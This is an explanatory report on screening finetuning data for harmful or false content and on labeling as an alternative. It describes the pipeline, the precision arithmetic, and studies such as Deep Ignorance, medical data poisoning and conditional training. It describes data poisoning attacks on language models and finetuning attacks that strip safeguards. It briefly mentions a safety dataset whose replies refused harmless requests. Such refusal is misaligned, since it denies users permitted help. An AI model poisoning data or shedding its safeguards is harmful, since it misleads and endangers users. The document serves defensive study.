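# Screening finetuning data for harmful or false content, and what filters and labels miss

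## How finetuning data is collected and screened

Finetuning means further training an already trained language model on a chosen set of examples, called the finetuning corpus, so that the model answers in a certain manner, refuses certain requests or does a narrow job such as sorting support tickets. The corpus may contain fifty conversations or nine million. Because the model learns to imitate these examples, developers check the corpus for harmful or false material before training. They use content filters, which are rules or models that keep or reject each example based on its text.

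People who screen finetuning data disagree about what to do with a bad example. Some would remove it, while others would keep it with a label that marks it as harmful or false. A third group thinks examples should be judged by measuring how training on them affects the model, not by their text.

### Where the examples come from

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its corpus, its filter scripts and the share of rows that each filter removed, so its pipeline is unusually easy to follow. The corpus for the smaller of its two reasoning models has 2,268,468 prompts. About 83,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, for which volunteers wrote the conversations. Some of the coding prompts come from a public code repository. Other models wrote most of the answers. DeepSeek R1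 answered the chat and safety prompts, and QwQ-32B answered much of the mathematics and code. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student.

Finetuning on answers written by other models is now normal. For *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assembled 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and rewrote none of the answers. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-OSS models had produced many of those answers for the datasets' original makers. The company Writer reports in its *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) that its whole post-training corpus is synthetic, though staff experts supplied some of the task prompts.

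Customers who finetune a vendor's model bring their own data, and they need very little of it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples, reports improvements from 50 to 100, and suggests capturing a larger model's answers as training data for a smaller one. (That service is closing. OpenAI shut out organizations new to finetuning in May 2026 and will accept no new self-serve jobs from January 6, 2027.)

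### What training does with an example

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the example, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made that token more likely. With $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ for the weights, training lowers the loss

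$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

by many small steps $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $m_t$ is a mask: 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce, 0 for tokens that it only reads. Chang and colleagues set the mask to 0 for system messages, users' turns and the output of tools, so that of 44.5 billion tokens in their corpus only 27.0 billion, or 60.8%, counted toward the loss.

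That formula has no term for truth or harm. The loss falls when the model gives a false sentence a higher probability, just as it does for a true one. Each probability depends on the tokens before it, so a warning next to a false sentence could in principle change what the model learns from it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) finetunes a large model with less compute than adjusting every weight. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries, LoRA uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training, and together they have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the number in $W$. A mirrored copy of Microsoft's documentation, *fine tuning*, lists speed and price as the advantages of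 low-rank training. LoRA doesn't change the loss, so a bad example still pushes the model toward imitating it.

### Accidents, attacks, and two kinds of bad content

Bad rows get into a corpus by accident or because someone put them there. Among the accidental examples, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a public safety dataset in which some replies refused harmless requests and others gave harmful answers to dangerous ones. A multilingual dataset from another project still had that project's model name in its answers. Some image captions used in an earlier stage of training contained scraps of an upstream developer's instructions to a captioning model, and the trained model occasionally reproduced them. When NVIDIA's engineers audited synthetic data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), they found that some teacher models occasionally wrote from the standpoint of a particular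 nation or party.

Data is poisoned when someone adds or alters training examples to make the model behave in a way its developer did not intend. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the data and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Screening can help only with data poisoning. Attackers have the opportunity to poison data because anyone can publish a dataset, and one public repository hosts more than 100,000 of them. The review calls an attack "clean label" if a human reader would judge every altered example to be correctly labeled, so checking for labeling mistakes would not catch it.

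Content can be harmful but true, like accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, or false but of little harm, like a wrong date for a treaty. A filter can often recognize harmful content from its vocabulary and subject, but recognizing a wrong date requires knowing the right one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, accordingly classify confident false output as a reliability problem, with noisy data as one common cause. They use "poisoning" only for cases with an attacker.

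Developers also use "contamination" to mean test questions that leak into training data and inflate a model's scores. This is a problem of fair measurement, not safety, but developers search for leaked questions with the same tools and publish the numbers more freely. Some of the best evidence on how well screening performs therefore comes from that work.

### The pipeline, step by step

The sequence of screening steps varies between laboratories, but it typically starts with steps that need few resources and can process every row, and leaves the more resource-intensive ones for later.

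Deduplication usually comes first. An exact pass computes a hash of each row, a short fingerprint of its characters, and drops rows whose fingerprints match. To find near-copies, many developers use MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of tokens (n-grams) and keeps a small signature for estimating how many n-grams two documents share. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses MinHash to propose pairs and an edit-distance comparison to confirm them, and accepts some wrong deletions in return for speed. Semantic deduplication turns each row into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meaning lie close together, and drops rows that lie too close to another. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a hash pass followed by a semantic one removed 11.6% of the tokens in the training pool. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), semantic deduplication removed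 more of the finetuning corpus than any other step.

Deduplication only compares rows with each other, so it keeps one copy of a harmful row whether that row occurs once or forty times. Developers also don't always want to remove repeats. The Olmo developers deliberately kept 16 answers to each prompt in one mathematics collection.

Keyword and pattern rules match strings of characters. The Olmo scripts delete answers that are cut off, rows that mention other developers' models or a training cutoff date, answers with a sentence repeated ten times or more, and answers in which at least 5% of the characters are Chinese, because the model is meant to stay in English. Most of these rules removed around 1% of a dataset or less. For the partisan answers, NVIDIA's engineers wrote patterns such as "our nation/party" and deleted every match. Rules are fast, and anyone can inspect them, but they miss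 reworded text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes the same weakness in n-gram matching, which fails when synonyms are substituted. Rules also ignore context, so a pattern that catches a slogan also catches an essay criticizing it.

Trained classifiers are models that learn from labeled examples to score text, for instance for toxicity. They handle rewording better than rules do. The labels may come from people or from a larger model. For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the developers had a 32-billion-parameter model rate documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its ratings across the corpus with less compute. For the first Apertus models, described in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the engineers asked volunteers to label a sample and used those labels to choose among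 several candidate classifiers.

The choice of classifier matters because classifiers disagree about what is unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, ran four safety classifiers over the same 7.94 million training images. The strictest flagged 12.76% of them as unsafe and the most lenient flagged 1.21%. These are images, not text, but a tenfold difference between off-the-shelf classifiers should worry anyone who reports that a corpus "passed" a safety filter.

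Customers of the large vendors report that screening sometimes rejects data they have legitimate reasons to use. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan of uploaded finetuning data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, which fails the job if anything exceeds a set severity. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, complained that the scan had rejected a file for violence when the flagged rows were essential for training a classifier. In another thread on the company's forum, SRILAKSHMI C (2025), a Microsoft moderator, conceded that the filters can misread clinical notes such as "suicidal thoughts denied" as unsafe. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported running every row through the company's own moderation model at a very strict threshold with no flags, yet the system still refused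 the file as unsafe. That may have been a false alarm, but the refusal notice also covers files that try to produce forbidden outputs, which a scan of single rows may not reveal.

An LLM judge is a language model with written instructions to read examples and rate or reject them. It can follow a long rubric and handles context far better than a rule does. In one comparison in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a judge built on Qwen 3 8B scored all 939,343 examples of the public Tulu 3 corpus from 0 to 5 for safety, and the researchers removed the worst-scoring 20%. A cut of that size removes nearly 188,000 rows whether or not that many are unsafe. The rubric goes well beyond overt harm and counts financial advice without a disclaimer as mildly unsafe. Judges can also check for falsehood. For LFM2, an ensemble of judges scored answers for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But a judge's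 knowledge is limited to what it learned in training, and developers tend to prefer a better check where one exists. The Olmo scripts run code answers against test cases, and the Apertus developers preferred tool-use data whose recorded steps had actually been executed over data that only a judge had approved. A judge that reads one row at a time also can't detect a pattern spread thinly over thousands of rows.

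Statistical outlier detection compares rows with one another. Software represents each row by its word counts or its embedding and flags the ones that lie far from the rest. A related measure is perplexity, $\exp(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}))$, which is high when a reference model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text of length $n$. *GR-SAP* (2026) removes queries with very low or very high perplexity, on the grounds that the former are trivial and the latter are noise. The Olmo developers filtered long documents in a similar way for an earlier stage of training, using a file-compression program and dropping the 20% that compressed best and the 20% that compressed worst.

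Outlier detection has the advantage of needing no list of forbidden topics, but it measures rarity, and rare examples may be good ones. The Apertus corpus includes 2,674 examples of Swiss German dialect among 3.7 million. They would look like outliers on word counts, even though the developers included them on purpose. The method also misses poisoned examples written to resemble the data around them.

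Human review can come before automated screening, after it, or both. At Liquid AI, the maker of LFM2, people screen whole datasets before any automated stage. Chang and colleagues used people at the end, to settle doubtful cases. Their search for leaked test questions produced 11,874 candidate matches with a single coding benchmark, and inspection showed that all of them came from the generic testing code of one task. A person can recognize that at once but could not read the whole corpus, because 9.01 million examples at one minute each would take about 150,000 hours.

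Some developers rewrite flawed examples instead of deleting them. Writer has two judge models agree on whether to keep, rewrite or remove each example. The Apertus developers had one model regenerate the replies in their flawed safety dataset and another verify the result. In GR-SAP, putting revised versions of unsafe replies back into the corpus produced safer models than leaving those examples out, perhaps because those examples are close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

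Vendors also test the finetuned model itself. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. OpenAI tests models in 13 categories, each with its own passing threshold. The two companies' categories cover harm, policy violations and sensitive data, but none is for false statements.

### What a label is

A label is a mark attached to an example to record its status. Labels work quite differently depending on whether they reach the model.

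An annotator, either a person or a model acting as a judge, reads an exchange and assigns it a category such as "violence" or "safe". The Apertus volunteers did this for a sample of rows. The category is a judgment about the exchange, and it is usually used to train or test a filter.

A machine-readable tag sits in a field beside the text, so software can act on it without reading the text. WildChat conversations carry tags for unsafe content that someone else's system assigned earlier, and the Olmo scripts drop chat rows based on those tags. This was one of the largest cuts in the pipeline. The stage that uses the tags removed 48.09% of one batch of 74,997 WildChat prompts, largely because of them, while the rules on format, repetition and language together removed a few percent.

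A tag stored in a separate field doesn't affect what the model learns from a row kept for training, because the tag isn't in the training text. Developers can change what the model learns by adding the tag to that text. The Apertus developers do this for audio, using a marker to indicate whether the model should transcribe a recording or continue it. They exclude the marker from the loss, so the model learns to respond to it without learning to produce it.

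A disclaimer is a label written in ordinary words inside the text, such as a sentence stating that what follows is false or fictional. Both the model and the filters process it with the rest of the text, and it can change how the filters rate that text. For example, under the rubric in *Follow the Gradient*, financial advice may count as mildly unsafe or not depending on whether it has a disclaimer.

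Whether a row is harmful can also depend on the reply. The three safety collections in the Olmo corpus contribute 89,642 prompts, about 4% of the total. Many of these prompts request something dangerous, and the developers include them so that the model learns to refuse. A filter based on topic alone would remove much of the data that teaches refusal.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a filter works. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The same definitions apply to harmful or false examples.

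Suppose a corpus has 52,000 rows and 1% of them, 520, are poisoned. A filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% sounds good. It sorts the corpus like this:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 468 | 2,574 | 3,042 |
| Kept | 52 | 48,906 | 48,958 |
| Total | 520 | 51,480 | 52,000 |

The filter removes 3,042 rows, of which 468 are poisoned, so its precision is about 15%. It discards more than five clean rows for every poisoned one and misses 52 poisoned rows, which make up about 0.1% of the data the developer trains on.

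The culprit is the scarcity of poison. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the corpus, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

and when $\pi$ is small, the clean rows dominate the denominator. With the same filter and poison in one row per thousand, precision drops below 2%. To reach even 50% in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

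A filter with low precision is tolerable if it is followed by a second check that takes little compute. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers looked for leaked test questions with two simple similarity measures, set to miss as little as possible, and then had an LLM judge examine each suspicious pair. The judge confirmed around 3% of the pairs as severe. If its verdicts were correct, that was the first stage's precision, and deleting everything flagged at that stage would have been very wasteful. The two stages together removed 20,671 examples, around 0.09% of the data.

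A filter's detection rate is much harder to measure than its precision. A developer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the rows the filter removed, but calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many bad rows the corpus held before filtering, which the developer doesn't know. Developers can instead plant known bad rows and count how many the filter finds, though this measures the detection rate only for the kinds of rows they planted.

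## The case for removing harmful and false content

The simplest argument for deleting bad examples is that a language model can't repeat a fact it never learned. If no training example contains a certain laboratory protocol, and the model can't work it out from the rest of its training data, no cleverly worded prompt will extract it.

People who favor removal also argue that screening data takes less work than correcting a model afterward. A developer can check a row once, before training, with a rule or a small model. After training, nobody has a reliable way to remove the row's influence from the model's billions of weights. The developer has to suppress the unwanted behavior with more training and keep testing whether that worked, because later training can undo the fix. If the developer has already published the weights, it can't recall the copies.

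Supporters of screening also expect most bad data to be crude. Nobody tried to hide the leaked model names and partisan answers that developers found in their corpora, so simple patterns caught them. Deliberately harmful examples can be just as blatant. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on ten explicitly harmful examples was enough to override many of the models' safety guardrails. Both models are now old, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result shows that very little bad data can do damage, but it is also a good argument for screening, because filters can read ten examples in moments and do well against material that crude.

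### Training a model without the dangerous papers

The best evidence for removal comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether leaving certain biology texts out of a model's training data would keep the model ignorant, even if someone later tried to teach it the missing material. The experiment was on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens of general text.

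The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about virology and laboratory methods, as a proxy for actual weapons instructions. The questions test knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. The benchmark's makers also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. A language model extracted these terms from 15,231 of those papers. A second pass discarded irrelevant terms, and a further check kept only those reasonably specific to the dangerous subjects, leaving 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of the terms skipped the second stage and went into the corpus, so 91.58% of the pretraining documents were cleared with very little computation.

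On a test set with many ordinary biology papers and other difficult cases, this blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Its precision was probably lower in the real corpus, where target documents are much rarer.

The second stage was a classifier finetuned from a small model called ModernBERT. It read the documents that the blocklist had flagged and could clear them. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labeled documents. Most of the expert-labeled ones were journal papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognize the same content in other formats. They set it to reject a document if any part of the text scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this low threshold to let fewer bad documents through, accepting that they would lose some good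 ones.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a separate mixture with more science and more examples of instructions. The main comparison is between three of the models:

- The baseline model trained on everything.
- For the "strong filter" model, the researchers deleted every document that the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the final mixture.
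- For the "weak filter" model, they used the blocklist alone for pretraining but let the classifier review flagged documents in the final mixture, where the two stages removed 4.96%.

The filtered models saw some documents more than once, so that all three trained on the same number of tokens.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. On the full benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the prompt contains the question but not the options. In this version, the model's choice is the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one to which it assigns the highest probability after adjusting for length.

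| Filtering | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they stayed well above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some questions still had exploitable patterns. Filtering hardly lowered their general scores, and the weak-filter model's average was slightly higher than the baseline's. To check whether the filtered models were simply worse at taking tests, the researchers trained the baseline and the weak-filter model on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them remained.

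Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the data took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ needed to train one model. About half of the filtering compute went into generating practice documents for the classifier, and a developer could reuse those documents for the next model.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the models on the papers that the filter was designed to exclude, both by adjusting all the weights and with LoRA. They made two passes through the collection, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. Each run took around 17 hours on two high-end processors.

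The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful text. In earlier studies, attackers undid similar safeguards within several hundred finetuning steps, and often in far fewer.

Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers finetuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't rise. Unrelated training can restore a model's access to material it has learned, but the filtered models had never learned this material.

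The researchers concede that ten thousand steps isn't a great obstacle in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They think data would be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

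A more basic limit of removal is that someone can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers made 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well, much like the baseline. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this attack, but no combination of defenses withstood finetuning together with a supplied text.

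How much this limit matters depends on who controls the model. A person who can already find the right paper gains less from a model that repeats its contents, though a model that searches the web on its own may find papers the person wouldn't. For a company that keeps its weights private, the limit could be useful. The researchers suggest serving everyone the same filtered model but giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

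### What carries over to finetuning

Finetuning starts with a model already trained on a huge corpus. If that corpus included the dangerous biology papers, deleting similar papers from the finetuning data does not remove what the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that finetuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If so, filtering finetuning data would mostly affect whether and how the model uses capabilities it already has.

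Some of the arguments for removal still hold despite this difference. The same filter design is easy to apply to finetuning data, because a finetuning corpus is far smaller than a pretraining corpus and a developer can run a classifier on all of it. Removal should also work for claims that the model would learn only from the finetuning corpus, such as a false claim about a new drug. And if a provider filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, a customer who wanted to teach it to the model would need to upload a large specialist collection, which is much easier to notice than ten bad rows.

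The evidence that filtering helps is weaker for behavior that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory method, from propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. To test the distinction, they used two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, who had filtered one model's pretraining data for toxic and harmful text. O'Brien's team finetuned both on 3,900 harmful exchanges and measured how often each complied with new harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When they instead put examples of harmful compliance in the prompt, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable.

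These models are small, so the result may not hold for large ones. It also concerns how filtering *pretraining* data affects a model that someone later attacks. Deleting a harmful reply from a finetuning corpus still prevents the model from imitating it, but finetuning data mostly teaches propensities, and the impressive results in *Deep Ignorance* are about knowledge.

### False content

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) tested how the share of false content in a finetuning corpus affects the finetuned model. Its dataset pairs questions with true answers and correct reasoning, and also with false ones, so the researchers could set the false share at will. That share was closely related to the models' scores on several benchmarks. Models trained on false answers also gave false answers to questions they could have answered correctly. Further training on good data repaired much of the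 damage but never restored full performance. The experiment dates from April 2024, so its exact numbers are a poor guide to current models, but the incomplete recovery supports the claim that screening out false data works better than retraining the model afterward.

Medicine is a more worrying case because a small amount of false text can do harm there. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

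The researchers targeted some medical concepts and kept others as controls. According to the study's supplementary information, depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent topics in The Pile, while specific medication names are among the rarest. That may help explain why so little misinformation is enough, since even a large corpus contains few true statements about a rarely mentioned drug to offset a false one.

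Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon who worked on the study, told NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team is based, that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data," which sounds like an argument for cleaning the data. The screening that Alber and colleagues propose instead checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags those that match no link in the graph. In their tests, this caught 91.9% of harmful content.

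Developers could in principle run the same check on training rows, but they would need an up-to-date database that covers the subject. Medicine has unusually many of these, while most of what people ask a chatbot has no comparable database. Even in medicine, a new and correct finding would look like an error until someone added it to the database.

Adding false text to training data doesn't always do the expected harm, however. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by adding misinformation. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers, with plausible errors in one version and near-nonsense in another, and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. They expected this to make the real facts harder to learn later. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and scores on the real biology questions rose on some tests. The researchers suspect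 that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models never learned a coherent false account. This doesn't conflict with the result from Alber and colleagues, who tested whether models would repeat falsehoods rather than whether falsehoods would block true knowledge. But the number of false rows in a corpus may be a poor guide to the harm they will do.

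Both of these experiments altered pretraining data. Attackers can also compromise a model through finetuning, which *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) treats as a threat to medical systems, along with malicious prompts.

### What providers check in customers' files

Companies that let customers finetune their models already screen out at least some kinds of harmful content. Microsoft scans uploaded files using thresholds that customers can't change. If a file fails, the customer gets a message with the categories of harm and an instruction to fix the data. Ayala found that customers with permission to loosen the filters on a finished model are still subject to the scan.

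OpenAI's public guide describes the test of the finished model at much greater length than any check on the uploaded file. If a model fails that test, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. The file check is visible mainly through its error message, which a user quoted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. One of the two reasons listed for blocking a file is "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies," which suggests that a file with a few such examples may pass. The exact limit isn't in the message, but it matters because ten examples did serious damage in the Stanford HAI experiment.

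Amazon uses automated classifiers to look for harmful content in what users send to models on its Bedrock service and what the models return, according to AWS's *Abuse detection* page. It may also apply them to models that customers have finetuned. Because these checks happen after training, they can reveal a model that behaves badly in use, but they don't keep bad examples out of the training data.

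OpenAI is closing its finetuning platform to customers, and Microsoft has advertised itself as the only provider of finetuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026. Models already finetuned through OpenAI will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Any bad data that got past the checks will therefore keep affecting users after OpenAI stops screening new files.

### Specifying harm, and seeing it

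A filter can only screen for content that someone has specified. O'Brien and colleagues had an unusual advantage because they could build their blocklist from thousands of papers that experts had already collected on the subjects to be removed. The collection also included the papers behind the benchmark questions, so the filter was well matched to the benchmark later used to test the models. A developer who worries about manipulative advice, or about a danger that no one has yet described, has no such collection to start from.

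Even in biology, someone has to decide where to draw the line, because the same fact may help one person make a vaccine and another make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such boundaries usually leave gray areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by targeting performance on the existing benchmark, which is reasonable in an experiment. A company with customers has to set the boundary itself, and it loses useful data if it filters too broadly.

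Removal also depends on the harm being visible in the text. That is a fair assumption for a paper on how a virus spreads or a reply that explains how to hurt someone, but it is less safe for a false statement, which may look exactly like a true one. The assumption fails when training on harmless text weakens a model's safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on encyclopedia articles weakened circuit breaking, and a filter could have checked every article without finding anything to remove.

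## The case for keeping risky content under a label

People who would rather label harmful and false text than remove it argue that a model needs examples of abuse and falsehood to learn to recognize them. An assistant for forum moderators has to interpret slurs, and one that checks rumors needs information about the rumors going around. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and lowered their scores on most kinds of question answering.

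Filters also throw out good text. In *FLUX* (2026), a filter that rejected whole documents removed 44.8% of the tokens left by the previous stage of the pretraining pipeline. The remaining text was better on average, but the filter discarded many documents in which only some lines were noisy. Safety classifiers make similar mistakes. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier gave 4.7% of documents a harm score of 3 or more. When the researchers checked a sample, 85% of the documents scored 3 and 98% of those scored 4 deserved a lower score.

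Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, warn that filtering can amplify social biases. If a toxicity filter flags a dialect, or words common in discussions of a minority group, it removes harmless text by and about those people, and the model learns less about them.

Better filters can reduce this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that errors in a classifier's training labels make filtering much worse, but that classifiers that judge single tokens work well even when trained on poor labels. Still, wrongly labeling text as risky does less damage than wrongly deleting it, because the model still trains on the text.

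Supporters also expect a label to let the model learn what bad text contains without learning to write it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the reasoning with a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If $w$ is a possible next token and $s$ is a possible source, an ordinary model in effect computes

$$P(w) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(w \mid s)$$

where every probability also depends on the text so far. $P(s)$ is the model's guess at the source. Pretraining text usually comes without information about its source, so models have to guess mainly from style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the guess and make the rest of the output more like Reddit. If every training document has a label for its source, the model can learn what text from each source looks like, and the developer can set $s$ directly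 when the model answers.

### Conditional training

Korbak and colleagues turned this idea into a simple procedure called conditional training:

1. Split each document into segments, such as sentences or lines of code, and score each segment with a classifier. For toxicity, the researchers used a model that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic.
2. Put a "good" marker before each segment that scores well enough and a "bad" marker before every other segment.
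3. Train on all of it with the ordinary loss, so that the model learns what kind of text follows each marker.
4. When the model generates text, start it with the "good" marker.

Developers also have to stop the model from producing the markers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) does this for toxicity by setting the probability of both markers to zero during generation.

Earlier researchers had put codes at the start of whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking each segment worked much better. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic text, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training.

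The researchers also compared conditional training with filtering, repeating the documents that passed the filter so that both models saw the same number of tokens. Filtering produced the best-formatted code and beat conditional training on a test of programming ability. But on the personal information and code tasks, it reduced general ability the most, as measured mainly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3.

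One weakness of the toxicity result is that the same classifier marked the training data and graded the output. The score shows that the model avoids text this classifier flags, but abuse that the classifier misses would get a "good" marker in training and a good grade afterward. The models also remained open to attack. Over ten rounds, another language model kept finding prompts that produced worse output, though for toxicity and personal information, models with conditional training resisted these attacks far better than models with ordinary training.

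The models in that study were tiny, but in a more recent experiment with larger ones, removing too much data also hurt performance. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had an LLM judge sort documents into five quality tiers and put the rating before each document. They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on labeled mathematics documents from the top tier alone, the top two tiers or the top three. Adding the second and third tiers consistently improved scores on two mathematics tests. With the top tier alone, scores eventually fell during training, probably because the model was repeating too small a set of documents. This supports keeping mediocre text, but the experiment didn't test the two lowest tiers, and the labels rated quality rather than harm.

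### Harmfulness tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, labeled harmful text in the training data for models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored web text from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the higher score. They inserted a special warning token at random places in unsafe passages only, so that it made up 5% of each passage's length.

The trained model can then help detect harm in its own output. A method called Safe Beam Search keeps several possible continuations of an answer and extends each by one token. It checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next, discards the half of the continuations with the highest probability of a warning, and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

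The researchers combined the tag with other changes to the pretraining data. They rewrote mildly harmful text with explanations of its risks, turned the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons. They gave every model the same kind of safety training, then finetuned each one on school mathematics problems, because even harmless finetuning can weaken safeguards. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this finetuning.

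| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags and Safe Beam Search also added | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model somewhat easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this is because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. But when O'Brien and colleagues finetuned this project's filtered model on harmful exchanges, it was slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. Both differences are small, and the direction may depend on the attack.

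The full recipe worked well, but the tag accounts for only part of the improvement. Most of it came from rewriting text and adding refusals and lessons. The last step also combines the tag with a new way of generating answers.

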